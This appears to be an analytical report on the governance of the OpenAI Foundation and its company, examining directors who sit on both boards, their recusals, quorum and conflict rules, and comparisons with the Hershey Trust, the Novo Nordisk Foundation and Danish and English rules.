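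In a stock market listing, the company would want a high price and satisfied investors, who might ask for an expiry date on the Class N shares or for some directors of their own. The Foundation would want its powers to last. The two could also disagree about when the Foundation may sell its shares. The Eyes on OpenAI coalition, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, wants the charity to diversify in case the value of AI companies collapses. The company would prefer that the Foundation, one of its largest shareholders, not sell soon after a listing, and underwriters usually ask large holders to wait. Directors who sit on both boards would decide both what the company asked for and what the charity accepted. Not For Private Gain wants the Foundation to publish its written approval of any step in a listing that requires it, and wants OpenAI to confirm that the Safety and Security Committee's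 contractual rights would survive the listing.

Paragraph 2 lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the Class N shares. Company directors might favour doing so because a conventional structure is easier to sell to investors. The charity would lose the right to appoint the company's board and every veto in paragraph 7, including the one that protects the safety rule in the company's charter. Giving up the shares would probably count as a change of control, which requires notice to California, though it isn't a charter amendment. Giving them up for nothing would be the clearest breach of the duty in *Oberly* to protect a charity's assets. Exchanging them for more ordinary shares would be harder to judge, because the directors would have to put a price on control. Investors pay extra for control in most takeovers, but there is no market price for the right to stop an AI company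 from changing its mission.

On paper, the Foundation's strongest position is in paragraph 13. The company must give it, for free, the staff, research, models and other support it reasonably needs for the mission, in a way that preserves the value of any intellectual property. If they disagree about what is reasonable, "the determination of the NFP Board" prevails. The company can't end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent.

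Suppose Kolter and Christiano asked for twenty of the company's engineers and a large amount of computing capacity so that the committee could test models itself. If managers refused, the dispute would go to the Foundation's board, where the dual directors have a large majority. The charity would be certain to win only if its directors wanted it to. They would also know that other shareholders bear about three-quarters of the cost of anything the company gives the Foundation, so investors could complain about a generous decision. The services contract is not public. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with this paragraph because it found no sign of Foundation staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although this could equally mean that the Foundation hadn't asked for any.

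The OpenAI Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with another project, and start assisting it, if that project shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. This creates a severe conflict because the mission might require a step that destroyed much of the company's value. If the directors classed it as a safety decision, they would be legally required to ignore the loss, whereas they would have to weigh the loss in a business decision. Not For Private Gain noted in 2025 that the commitment would legally bind the company only if its certificate of incorporation included it. The certificate does not include it.

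### Requesting and granting the same approval

The approvals in paragraph 7 are meant to make the company ask the Foundation before changing the terms of the Foundation's control. The earlier vote counts showed that nine directors can both request an approval at the company and grant it at the Foundation, even if both foundation-only directors object. The table lists what each approval protects and whether California would get advance notice under paragraph 19.

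| The company wants to | What the Foundation's approval protects | 21 days' notice to California? |
|---|---|---|
| Amend its governance guidelines | Rules on how the company's own directors behave | No |
| Amend Article III of its charter | The mission, and the rule that only the mission counts on safety | Yes for the mission; unclear for the safety rule |
| Sell itself or its material assets | The value of the stake, and control of the technology | Yes for a change of control; not for every asset sale |
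| Issue more Class N shares | The Foundation's position as sole holder | Only if this changed control or needed a charter amendment that reduced its rights |
| Create other stock that votes on directors | The Foundation's sole right to appoint the board | Yes, if it amends the charter to end that right |
| Change its charter or bylaws to the Class N holder's particular disadvantage | The Foundation's other special rights | For material changes to the charter, but not the bylaws |

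The governance guidelines are the clearest example of people approving their own rules. The company's directors could propose looser guidelines for themselves, approve them on the Foundation's behalf and tell nobody outside OpenAI.

The last approval has a different weakness, because the company's board would be the first to judge whether a change harms the Class N holder disproportionately and so needs consent. If the board raised the majority needed to dismiss the chief executive from two-thirds of the outside directors to three-quarters, the Foundation's oversight would become harder, but the company could argue that the change affected every shareholder equally and needed no approval. California would receive no notice either, because the change would be to the bylaws.

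A sale of the company is probably the decision that dual directors would find hardest to approve without scrutiny, because it would be public, the Foundation would need an independent valuation, and the attorney general could examine the terms beforehand. Smaller approvals matter more because the directors could grant them quietly, and several together could weaken the charity's position without any one attracting attention.

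### The case for overlap

OpenAI's simplest argument is that the two bodies have the same mission. By the reasoning in *Trados*, directors have no conflict when the interests they serve are aligned. This argument is strong on safety decisions, where the charter makes the company's duty match the charity's, but weaker on money. Orson Aguilar, a leader of Eyes on OpenAI, told the Chronicle that essentially the same board could hardly both pursue a charitable mission and maximise profits. He overstated the company's duty, because a PBC doesn't have to maximise profits. But its directors do have to weigh shareholders' interests, and the Foundation's directors do not.

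A better argument for the overlap is that parent organizations normally control subsidiaries by putting their own people on the board. All nine of the company's directors also serve the Foundation, so each owes it a personal duty that the states can enforce. If the boards were fully separate, as some critics want, the company's directors would owe the mission exclusive loyalty only on safety, and the attorneys general would have no direct claim against any of them.

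One reply is that the method depends on which organization the shared directors are loyal to first. Signal's officers worked for Signal, so the overlap served the parent. At OpenAI, the parent has few staff, while the subsidiary has the money, the information and the chief executive. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* claimed that OpenAI as a whole had functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, with the nonprofit only formally in control.

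Shared directors also know the business and hear about a new model, contract or financial problem when the company does, rather than in a later briefing. But this justifies giving Foundation directors access to the company's information more than it justifies giving them votes on its decisions. Kolter's role as an observer shows that the Foundation can have well-informed directors who take no part in those decisions.

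OpenAI also wanted to keep its two boards aligned. Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long term AGI mission* said the company would advance the mission through research and the Foundation through philanthropy, with shared directors to keep governance from fragmenting. Sharing directors between two boards would not have prevented the crisis of November 2023, when a handful of directors nearly brought the company down, though supporters of the arrangement can point to it. OpenAI had only one governing board at the time, and that board's dispute was with the chief executive.

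The argument about rival boards still has some merit for the future, because a Foundation board that shared no members with the company's could replace all the company's directors over a misunderstanding. A few shared directors would reduce that risk, so the Foundation doesn't need nine of its eleven directors to serve on both boards.

### The case against

The most direct objection is that people are poor judges of their own decisions. Directors who have approved a funding round at the company have already heard the arguments for it, and perhaps defended it to investors. If they then opposed it on the charity's behalf, they would have to admit that they had been wrong or had put the charity second.

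Defenders can answer that boards often reconsider their own decisions, and that the second vote is on a different question. At the company, the directors ask whether a deal is good on balance, and at the Foundation they ask whether it serves the mission. A director might honestly answer yes to the first and no to the second. This defense holds only if the directors actually have the second discussion. Separate papers, separate lawyers and minutes recording the Foundation's own reasons would be evidence that they had. OpenAI has published none of these, and Not For Private Gain was still asking in September 2026 whether the Foundation's board had its own counsel.

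Divided loyalty is a different objection because it applies even to a decision the directors have never considered. In *The Duty of Loyalty*, Block, Maimone and Ross define loyalty as independent judgment unaffected by personal financial interest. Someone who sits on both boards can meet that definition and still have a conflict, because they owe duties to two organizations. Nicole Seligman, for example, has no known business tie to OpenAI, but on a share sale she would owe separate duties to the company and the charity.

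OpenAI's best reply is that Delaware anticipated this problem and chose to manage it. *Weinberger* lets dual directors act if they are fair to both sides, and suggests an independent negotiating group when that is too hard. The states reviewed the overlap for months and accepted it with conditions. This is a fair legal answer, but it relies on the dual directors to notice when a matter has become too hard for them and to hand it over. Not For Private Gain made the same point when it called the board's ability to recognise that problem one of the most consequential tests of its loyalty.

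The objections are strongest for decisions about money and control, because the duties differ there, paragraph 8 doesn't help, and the charity has few people who could negotiate for it. On safety, where the duties coincide, the remaining worry is about the directors' habits and incentives.

### The annual training

Apart from the two foundation-only seats, the states' main remedy for divided loyalty is training. Under paragraph 21, everyone who sits on both boards must attend annual training on the fiduciary duties they owe to each organization. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers who are experts in corporate and nonprofit governance give the training.

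Training can prevent some mistakes. Signal's directors went wrong partly by treating their study as Signal's private business, and a good lawyer could have told them that UOP's other directors needed to see it. Several of OpenAI's dual directors made their careers in ordinary companies, where the parent and the subsidiary seldom have such different purposes, so they may need reminding that the Foundation isn't just another investor.

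The chief compliance officer is an odd choice of teacher, because the officer works for the company and part of the job is to teach directors when they should oppose it on the charity's behalf. Nothing suggests that the officer would do this dishonestly, but an employee is unlikely to choose examples in which the company's managers are the problem. The memorandum doesn't specify who selects the outside lawyers, or prevent them from being the company's regular advisers.

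The training's stated aim is also inaccurate. It is supposed to ensure that the directors' duties are "to the mission, not to private or other interests". This is correct for the Foundation, and for the company on safety. On everything else, the company's directors must also consider shareholders and the people the company affects, so teaching the sentence literally would misinform them about their legal duties. Accurate training would have to explain that the two duties can conflict, and the memorandum gives no instructions for that situation.

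Not For Private Gain presumes that OpenAI has held the training, though it found no public confirmation and didn't expect any. Kolter and Christiano don't have to attend, because the requirement covers only dual directors. The Foundation could improve the training cheaply by hiring its own lawyer to teach it, inviting all eleven directors, and using real decisions from the past year as examples. That lawyer could also advise the Foundation when the company next asks for its approval.

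## When do directors step aside, and what does recusal leave uncovered?

Sam Altman has testified that he steps aside when OpenAI deals with companies he has invested in. In the one case he explained in detail, he stayed out of the decision to go ahead and the final approval of terms, which leaves much of a negotiation uncovered. No public record shows a director stepping aside because he or she serves on both the Foundation's board and the company's. If all nine directors who serve on both stepped aside at once, the company's board would be empty and the Foundation's would have two members left, normally too few to act under Delaware law.

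### What the conflict policy requires

In its tax return for 2024, OpenAI reported that the Foundation regularly monitors and enforces its conflict-of-interest policy. The form requires a description of how, and OpenAI's answer covers only the directors' and officers' disclosures and the Audit Committee's oversight. It doesn't mention recusal or explain who decides whether an interest is a conflict.

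OpenAI used to tell the tax authorities that the public could see its conflict-of-interest policy on request. In its 2024 return, it said that no documents are available "except as required by law", and the law generally doesn't require a charity to publish such a policy.

Under the Internal Revenue Service's sample conflict-of-interest policy for charities, a director with a financial interest may present the facts but then leaves while the others decide whether there is a conflict and vote on the deal. Pay from any organization the charity deals with counts as a financial interest. OpenAI's for-profit companies paid every director in 2024. If the company still pays the dual directors and the Foundation uses the sample's wording, all nine would have to declare an interest whenever the Foundation deals with the company. Charities can write their own rules, however, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed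 what it chose.

The company must also have a conflict policy under the agreements with the attorneys general, according to Not For Private Gain. The list of changes that need the Foundation's approval includes changes to the company's governance guidelines but doesn't mention the conflict policy. Unless the policy is part of those guidelines, the company may be able to relax it without the Foundation's approval.

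### What directors have done about personal conflicts

The table lists the cases with some public documentation, and two where it would be useful.

| Director | Matter | What is on record |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Power agreements with Helion, 2024 and March 2026 | He testified that he stepped aside from the decision to proceed and the final terms |
| Altman | $200 million data deal with Reddit, announced in May 2024 | He took part, by his account at the board's request |
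| Altman | Dealings with Cerebras and Stripe | Only general testimony that he stepped aside where appropriate |
| Altman | Possible OpenAI shares for himself | No recusal on record |
| Taylor | Matters affecting his company, Sierra | OpenAI has published no list of recusals |
| Christiano | OpenAI matters and all model evaluations, in his government post | The Foundation announced his recusal in September 2026 |

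Helion Energy is a start-up trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. Altman invested $375 million in it in 2021 and chaired its board from 2015 until March 2026. GeekWire reported from the *Musk v. Altman* trial that he owned about a third of the company, a stake worth roughly $1.65 billion in late 2025. He testified that he had consistently recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion. When Musk's lawyer asked what that meant, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms".

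Someone can influence a deal long before either of those steps. Altman acknowledged that a "huge percentage" of his time went into securing energy and computing capacity for OpenAI while he chaired Helion, which hoped to sell it energy. He added that OpenAI had never bought power from Helion and that the 2024 agreement only gave it the opportunity to do so. He also said he wasn't familiar with the details of the 2026 agreement, which suggests that he had kept a greater distance by then.

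Another Helion proposal is harder to reconcile with a full recusal. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote that Altman had proposed an OpenAI investment of roughly $500 million in Helion, at a valuation of about $35 billion. That was more than six times Helion's previous value, so Altman's stake would have grown to around $10 billion on paper. Some employees reportedly avoided the internal chat channel about the idea because they feared their messages might end up in court. The committee's letter describes a proposal, not a completed investment. But a recusal that begins with the decision to proceed still lets a director suggest the deal.

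Helion had worried someone at OpenAI before. In testimony reported in Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, Shivon Zilis, the former director close to Musk, said a proposal for a large energy supply agreement with Helion was one of several incidents that made her question Altman's candor. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, both had a financial interest in Helion, which hadn't yet shown that it could produce fusion power at scale.

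Investors often know promising suppliers, and OpenAI would lose something if Altman could never introduce one. A Helion spokesperson told GeekWire that Altman had recused himself from a potential deal and had left Helion's board so the companies could explore working together. This is a reasonable way to handle an introduction if people without an interest in the deal then judge it, but they may be hard to find among the executives who report to him. The House committee noted that Brockman holds stakes in two start-ups backed by Altman and a percentage of Altman's family fund. The outside directors, rather than Altman's deputies, therefore need to make the decision when he steps aside.

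Altman didn't step aside from OpenAI's data deal with Reddit, although he owned a significant stake in Reddit. He testified that the deal grew out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he had the most context. Directors can allow this if they know about the stake and judge the resulting deal themselves. When OpenAI announced the deal, it disclosed his shareholding and said that its chief operating officer had led the partnership and its independent directors had approved it. It didn't mention that Altman had taken part.

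Financial disclosures at the trial showed that Altman held stakes worth more than $2 billion in companies doing business with OpenAI, mostly in Helion. Musk's lawyers also questioned him about the payments company Stripe and the chip start-up Cerebras, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI had agreed that January to buy more than $10 billion of computing capacity from Cerebras. Altman's general answer was that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself as appropriate, The Mendocino Voice reported. Without minutes or dates, people outside OpenAI cannot check this.

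Altman's own pay is a simpler case. Taylor said in September 2024 that the board had discussed giving Altman equity but had decided nothing. It isn't publicly known whether Altman left the room for that discussion. The California memorandum now reserves decisions on executive pay at the company for a committee of independent directors, so he couldn't vote there on a grant to himself.

Taylor's position is more awkward, because Sierra buys OpenAI's models and competes with some of its products. He could easily leave a discussion of Sierra's contract, but a decision on model prices or a new customer-service product would affect Sierra too. If he stepped aside from all such matters, both boards would often meet without their chair. Recusal from the contract alone would leave most of the conflict uncovered.

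### Christiano's recusal from government work

Paul Christiano's recusal protects the government from his conflict of interest, but it doesn't protect the Foundation. The OpenAI Foundation announced that in his post at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation he would step aside from OpenAI matters and "all model evaluations", which would include evaluations of rival developers' models. The agency loses a good deal, since evaluating advanced models had been a large part of his work there.

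The breadth of Christiano's recusal makes sense under federal criminal law, which bars officials from taking part in matters that affect the finances of an organization they serve as directors, even if they own no stake themselves. Christiano has no OpenAI equity, but the Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI, and an evaluation of a rival could affect that wealth. The law covers recommendations, advice and investigations as well as final decisions. Altman's description of his Helion recusal was much narrower.

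The announcement doesn't say whether Christiano will step aside when the Foundation discusses the agency's findings on OpenAI's models. He would know the agency's methods well but would also be judging his colleagues' work.

### Inquiries by Congress and the states

In a letter dated 8 May 2026, the House committee's Republican chairman, James Comer, asked OpenAI for all its conflict policies since 2015 and a briefing on the audit committee that reviews directors' and officers' conflicts, both by 22 May. The letter is part of an investigation into whether companies use nonprofits' capital to inflate the value of start-ups in which their executives have stakes. Comer also repeated the *Journal*'s report that OpenAI's directors in 2023 were troubled by how little they knew about Altman's investments.

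The committee's concern about donated money doesn't apply well to OpenAI. The charity received $4,433 in contributions in 2024 and had about $14 million in cash at year-end, so a $500 million investment in Helion would have used the business's money. The investment could still have harmed the charity, which controlled the business and had a claim on its future profits.

Four days after the House letter, ten state attorneys general wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* names all ten states, although The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* reports six. The attorneys general accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing" and asked for especially strict scrutiny of OpenAI's filings. They said they were concerned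 about public pensions, which might have to buy OpenAI shares through index funds, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026).

The letters contained accusations and a request for scrutiny, not findings. All the signatories were Republicans, and neither California nor Delaware, the two states that supervise the Foundation, joined them. Both letters concerned Altman's investments, not how directors handle their duties to two boards.

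A stock market listing would answer some of these questions. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected OpenAI's confidential filing to bring closer scrutiny of its dealings with insiders. American securities rules require a prospectus to list such transactions above $120,000 and describe how the company approves them. But on 29 September Altman postponed the listing until OpenAI could "make confident safety decisions", according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026). The delay also postpones disclosure, though there is no sign that this was his reason for it.

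### Why stepping aside can't resolve a conflict of office

Recusal works for a personal stake because it removes one person and leaves the decision to colleagues who don't share the interest. If Altman sits out a vote on Helion, the company's eight outside directors can still decide. The conflict also ends when the deal ends or he sells his shares.

Sitting on both boards gives a director a conflict whenever the interests of the Foundation and the company differ, for example over the price of new shares, the terms of a listing or the support the company gives the Foundation. Nearly all the other directors share this conflict. If the company asked the Foundation to approve a new class of voting stock and only Altman stepped aside, eight people who might already have approved it for the company could still approve it for the Foundation.

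A director who sits on both boards and relies on recusal would also have to stay out of the matter on both sides, including the preparation, because abstaining from one side's vote didn't protect the directors in *Weinberger*.

### What happens if the dual directors leave

A board can act only if it has a quorum. Under section 141 of Delaware's corporation law, that is a majority of all the directors unless the bylaws set a lower number, which can't be less than one-third. The usual quorum is therefore six for the Foundation's eleven directors and five for the company's nine. Bylaws could normally lower these to four and three.

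| Who leaves the meeting | Foundation directors left | Company directors left |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | 10 | 8 |
| The six directors with business ties to OpenAI or its industry | 5 | 3 |
| All nine dual directors | 2 | 0 |

The middle row shows that personal conflicts alone could stop either board from acting under the usual quorum, though a matter that affected all six directors at once would be rare. If all nine dual directors stepped aside, the remaining directors couldn't meet even the lowest ordinary quorum.

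Delaware lets corporations without stock, such as the Foundation, set a quorum below one-third, but only in their certificate of incorporation, not in their bylaws. Certificates are public records, but the Foundation's current bylaws aren't published, and OpenAI's public descriptions of its structure don't mention a quorum rule. A general quorum of two would be dangerous, because any two directors, including two dual directors, could act for the charity at a poorly attended meeting. A lower quorum would be safer if it applied only when the other directors had stepped aside because of a conflict.

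The dual directors could instead stay in the room without voting. Section 144 of the same law allows directors with an interest to count towards a quorum. But a board normally acts by a majority of the directors present, so with eleven in the room a motion needs six votes, and Zico Kolter and Christiano would be the only ones voting. Section 144 also refers to approval by disinterested directors who are fewer than a quorum, but that wording protects a transaction from legal challenge and doesn't clearly replace the ordinary voting rule.

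A dual director who sat out the board's vote could still vote on some transactions as a member, unless the conflict policy covers both roles. The Foundation's legal members are its directors, and the 2024 return states that the members approve changes to the governing documents and "certain material transactions".

The nine could also divide themselves between the two sides. Four could join Kolter and Christiano in acting only for the Foundation, while the other five act only for the company. Each group would be just large enough for its board's usual quorum. Each side would have its own negotiators, but the four would still owe duties to the company, and all nine would be colleagues again at the next meeting. This arrangement would suit a routine contract better than a sale of the Foundation's control.

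### What section 144 offers

Section 144 protects transactions in which directors have a conflict, and Delaware rewrote it in March 2025. If the conditions are met, a court can't undo the deal or award damages against the directors because of their conflict. The main route has several steps:

1. The directors with an interest disclose it, along with the important facts about the deal and their part in it.
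2. The board or a committee considers the deal in good faith and without gross negligence.
3. A majority of the disinterested directors on that body approve it.
4. If most of the board isn't disinterested, a committee of at least two directors must approve or recommend it, and the board must have determined that each of them is disinterested.

A deal that meets none of these conditions can still stand if it is fair to the corporation.

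Delaware's rules for nonstock corporations apply section 144 to charities but leave out one option that companies have, approval by a vote of disinterested stockholders. The Delaware Supreme Court had already drawn on the section in *Oberly*, when it let neutral approval protect a charity's deal with its directors.

Section 144 has limits for a charity, however, because it deals with claims that directors had a conflict. An attorney general could accept that Kolter and Christiano had properly approved a deal and still argue that the deal abandoned the mission. The *Oberly* duty to advance a charity's stated purpose would support that claim, and section 144 doesn't clearly block it.

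Whether a dual directorship alone counts as an interest is less certain. The section covers deals between corporations that share directors, so it would apply to a contract between the Foundation and the company. But whether a shared director is disinterested depends on the director's material interests and relationships, not on the dual directorship alone. A relationship is material if it would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity.

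OpenAI could argue that the definition doesn't mention holding two offices, and that the two bodies have the same mission. Under the law, nomination by an interested party also isn't, by itself, evidence that a director is biased, which helps the company's directors, all of whom the Foundation appointed. However, a dual director owes continuing legal duties to the other side and probably receives fees from the company, which is a closer tie than a nomination. *Weinberger* and *Trados* both treated divided duties as a conflict once the two sides' interests diverged. A court would probably do the same in a dispute over money or control, though the 2025 wording could support the opposite result.

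If dual office does count, the Foundation has two eligible committee members, Kolter and Christiano. Before Christiano joined in September 2026 it had only one, so it couldn't have used the committee route for more than ten months after the recapitalization. All nine company directors also serve the Foundation, so none is eligible. The company would need a vote of its disinterested stockholders or proof that the deal was fair. Appointing a few company directors with no seat at the Foundation would fix this, but those directors would owe the charity no direct duty.

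### A committee with its own lawyers

The Foundation could avoid most of the quorum problem by setting up a standing committee of its foundation-only directors. Delaware allows a board to give a committee nearly all its powers, and the committee has its own quorum. The committee could decide whether to approve changes the company asks for, to sell or give up shares, or to insist on more support from the company. The full board would keep all other decisions, including grants.

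The committee would need lawyers who didn't also work for the company. On its 2024 return, the charity reported spending $75,163 on accounting and nothing on lawyers, in a year that ended with OpenAI proposing to remove the charity's control of the business. The for-profit companies may have paid for legal advice, but lawyers paid by the company shouldn't represent the charity in negotiations against it. The Foundation could now easily afford its own lawyers.

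A two-member committee meets the minimum under section 144, but it could deadlock, and it would fall below the minimum if either member resigned or had a personal conflict. Both members already sit on the Safety and Security Committee and have other jobs, and both are AI researchers with no known background in corporate finance, so they would depend heavily on their advisers. A third foundation-only director, ideally someone who had negotiated large transactions, would solve several of these problems.

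If the committee were negotiating with the company, its members could hear the company's strategy through their role as observers there. They should leave the company's discussions of the negotiation, because otherwise its other shareholders could complain that the Foundation had an unfair advantage. However, the California memorandum gives the company no clear right to exclude Kolter.

OpenAI might object that two people shouldn't be able to block the company's plans, especially after four directors nearly brought it down in 2023. A narrower version, in which the full board could approve only what the committee had recommended, would meet much of this objection. Kolter and Christiano could stop a harmful concession but couldn't force anything through or replace anyone, even company directors who ignored the mission. The narrower version would still be enough for approvals and share deals,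 where the main danger is giving something away too easily.

The committee would also need protection from the directors it constrains. The dual directors have the votes to create it, and a board can normally dissolve a committee it has created. Putting the committee in the bylaws would help only a little, because the Foundation's members, who are the same eleven people, approve amendments. A written commitment to the two attorneys general would be harder to undo. It could also settle whether the committee's decision counts as the decision of the "NFP Board", which has the final say under the California memorandum on what support the company owes.

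## How do other charities that control companies separate the two boards?

Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors also vote on the company's board, a larger share than at the best-known charities that control companies. Pennsylvania's attorney general limited the Hershey Trust to three seats on the board of the Hershey chocolate company. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark keeps its directors off the boards of its operating companies, with one temporary exception. But some Danish foundations have exactly the same people on both boards, and the English charity regulator accepts nearly complete overlap if each board has at least one member who isn't on the other.

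### The Hershey Trust

Milton Hershey, who founded the chocolate company, left his fortune in trust to run a school for poor children. The same people serve as directors of the school and of the trust company that manages the money. *Hershey Trust agrees to changes amid allegations of corruption* (DuVall, 2016) reported that the trust had $12 billion and held 30 percent of the chocolate company's shares and 81 percent of its votes. Like the OpenAI Foundation, the trust controls a company that outside investors mostly own.

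The Hershey Trust's limit on shared directors dates from a 2013 settlement with the state. According to Nonprofit Issues' *New PA Attorney General Settles with Hershey Trust Trustees*, no more than three of the trust's directors may sit on the chocolate company's board, and no more than one on the board of its sister company, which runs resorts. The settlement dealt largely with pay. LeRoy Zimmerman, a former state attorney general, had reportedly earned about $500,000 a year from three related boards. The cap is therefore weaker evidence of concern about divided loyalty than its wording suggests.

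The state investigated again because it doubted that the trust was keeping to those terms, according to JD Supra's *The Hershey Governance Settlement* (2016). By then the trust had been through months of infighting, according to Fortune's *Hershey Trust Reaches In-Principle Reform Agreement* (2016). Three of the trust's directors sat on the chocolate company's board, Food Dive reported, so the trust was at the limit.

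The second settlement, signed on 29 July 2016, required five of the trust's ten directors to leave by the end of 2017. Nonprofit Issues' *PA OAG Reaches New Agreement With Trustees of Hershey School* lists the new limits on directors' service as one-year terms, a ten-year maximum with one extra year in exceptional circumstances, and no re-election from age 75. The trust also had to use its "best efforts" to expand its board to 13.

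The Hershey trust must give Pennsylvania's attorney general 30 days' written notice before it elects a director, with the candidate's résumé and any relationship to existing directors (FOX43's *Office of Attorney General reaches agreement with Hershey Trust Company* (2016)). The notice gives officials time to object but doesn't let them veto a candidate. California has no right to such notice, and a similar term would be useful at OpenAI.

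The trust and the chocolate company have clashed more than once. In 2002 the trust's directors tried to sell the company to diversify the school's wealth, but the state attorney general won a court order blocking the sale. In 2007 the trust, unhappy with the company's results, replaced most of the company's directors. Some of OpenAI's critics also want its Foundation to diversify, which could lead to a similar dispute.

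None of the reported Hershey terms concerns the chocolate company's chief executive. John Bilbrey, the chief executive in 2016, was not a director of the trust.

### The Novo Nordisk Foundation

The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark is the closest financial match for the OpenAI Foundation. It owns an investment company, Novo Holdings, which controls the drugmaker Novo Nordisk and the biotechnology company Novonesis. Novo Holdings reports in *The Novo Group* that it holds more than 25 percent of the ordinary capital and more than 70 percent of the votes in each. Its preferred shares carry ten votes each, while ordinary shares carry one.

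The Novo Nordisk Foundation oversees the drugmaker Novo Nordisk through a holding company, Novo Holdings, so it doesn't need to share directors with the drugmaker. The foundation's *Novo Group Governance Principles*, which its board approved on 6 November 2025, let a person serve on two boards only if they are next to each other in this chain, so no one can sit on the boards of both the foundation and Novo Nordisk. Novo Holdings picks two people to represent the foundation on each operating company's board, and the chairs of those companies must be independent.

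The Novo Nordisk Foundation set these rules itself and broke three of its principles eight days after approving them. Earlier in 2025, after disappointing sales of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, the Foundation had asked for more influence on Novo Nordisk's board and raised the need for a faster change of chief executive. The Foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had run Novo Nordisk from 2000 to 2016, joined the company's board meetings as an observer.

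In October the two sides failed to agree on a new board. BNN Bloomberg's *Novo Nordisk chair, board members to quit after dispute with top shareholder* (2025) described the dispute as one over the pace of change. The Greek news site Liberal.gr's *Επίσημα η αλλαγή «φρουράς» στην ηγεσία της Novo Nordisk* reported that Helge Lund, the outgoing chair, told shareholders the two sides had also disagreed about governance principles. Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that Lund, his vice chair and five other directors stepped down at a shareholders' meeting on 14 November, which elected Sørensen as chair.

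He remained chair of the Foundation, so he now chairs both the charity and the company it controls. He left the board of Novo Holdings to avoid chairing all three. His departure broke a third principle, which requires the Foundation's chair or vice chair to be chair or vice chair of Novo Holdings as well. In the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Novo Group Governance Principles Temporary Exceptions*, the Foundation's board explained that the need for experienced leadership "currently outweighs the need to ensure arm's length relationship". He is to serve for two or three years, support the new management and find a successor. The Foundation's rules require it to set a time limit on any exception, record the exception in the board's minutes and review it every year.

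Some investors disliked the change. Norway's state investment fund, which held 1.6 percent, abstained from voting on Sørensen in November 2025 and again in March 2026, citing concerns about shareholder protection (Chopping (2026), in *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman*). According to Novo Nordisk, only two of the five directors elected by shareholders were independent at the end of 2025. By mid-2026, five of eight were (Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*). Sørensen told investors that the Foundation didn't want to be this involved for the long term, according to BioSpace's *Novo Foundation replaces pharma's board, revealing deep divisions over leadership*.

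Defenders of overlapping boards at OpenAI can point out that when Novo Nordisk was in trouble, the Novo Nordisk Foundation decided it needed its own chair on the company's board. Critics can reply that this exception covers one person, has an end date and comes with published reasons. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's directors could also judge the company's record without having voted on the decisions behind it, which directors who sit on both OpenAI boards cannot do. But the Novo Nordisk Foundation intervened because it thought the company was too slow, so the case doesn't show that separate boards help a charity restrain a business.

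According to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *FAQ*, a board member leaves the room when the board discusses his or her position, and the board elects its chair every year.

### Denmark's national recommendations

A Danish committee writes governance recommendations for commercial foundations, meaning foundations that own businesses. The latest version applies to financial years starting on or after 1 January 2025, according to Moalem Weitemeyer's *New Recommendations On Foundation Governance (Commercial Foundations)* (2025).

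Under recommendation 2.3.5, most of a foundation's directors should not also be directors or executives of its subsidiaries, unless the subsidiary is a wholly owned holding company. Bikuben Foundation's *Recommendations on foundation* (2020) responded to an earlier version of the committee's recommendations that already included this one. It reported that none of the foundation's directors held such a role at its three subsidiaries.

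In its *Statutory report on foundation governance*, the Novo Nordisk Foundation reported that three of its ten directors sat on subsidiaries' boards in 2025. That count omits Sørensen's post at Novo Nordisk, which the report mentions elsewhere, so the true figure may be four. Either figure passes the test, which would allow no more than five of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors to serve on the company's board.

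The company's chief executive could be one of the five, since the recommendation counts executives together with directors and doesn't exclude them separately. But a second recommendation, 2.4.1, is that at least a third of a foundation's directors be independent. A director doesn't count as independent if they received substantial pay from a subsidiary in the past five years, other than for serving on the foundation's own board. On this basis, the Novo Nordisk Foundation treated its chair and two others as not independent because of their posts in the group. On that reading, if OpenAI's company pays its directors substantial fees, at most two of the Foundation's eleven directors, Kolter and Christiano, would count as independent, and four would be needed to reach a third.

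A foundation can depart from a recommendation if it explains why and what it did instead, and an adequate explanation counts as compliance. The Danish article *Justerede anbefalinger for god fondsledelse 2025* gives a compliance rate of 85 percent for 2024, but that rate therefore doesn't show how many foundations keep their boards separate.

Danish law also requires a foundation to be independent, which is a firmer limit than the recommendations. In Erhvervsstyrelsen's *Uafhængighed i [Fond 1] og [Fond 2]* (2021), the Danish Business Authority found that two foundations lacked this independence because all their directors also made up the entire board of another body. That body appears to have been the foundations' only grant recipient, not a company they owned, so the decision is a weak precedent for a case like OpenAI's.

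The authority must also approve any change to a foundation's purpose. Since September 2026 it has made this decision alone, and it may approve a change only if the existing purpose has become impossible, very difficult or inappropriate to follow (Bech-Bruun's *New Rules For Commercial Foundations* (2026)). The California memorandum gives Bonta's office no comparable power over OpenAI's mission.

### The English Charity Commission

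The Charity Commission regulates charities in England and Wales, many of which own small companies that raise money for them. Its *Trustees trading and tax* (2016) recommends, as good governance, that at least one trustee be neither a director nor an employee of the company, and that at least one company director be neither a trustee nor an employee of the charity. Everyone else may serve on both boards. When the interests of the charity and the company conflict, the "unconflicted" trustees and directors should advise their colleagues on what to do.

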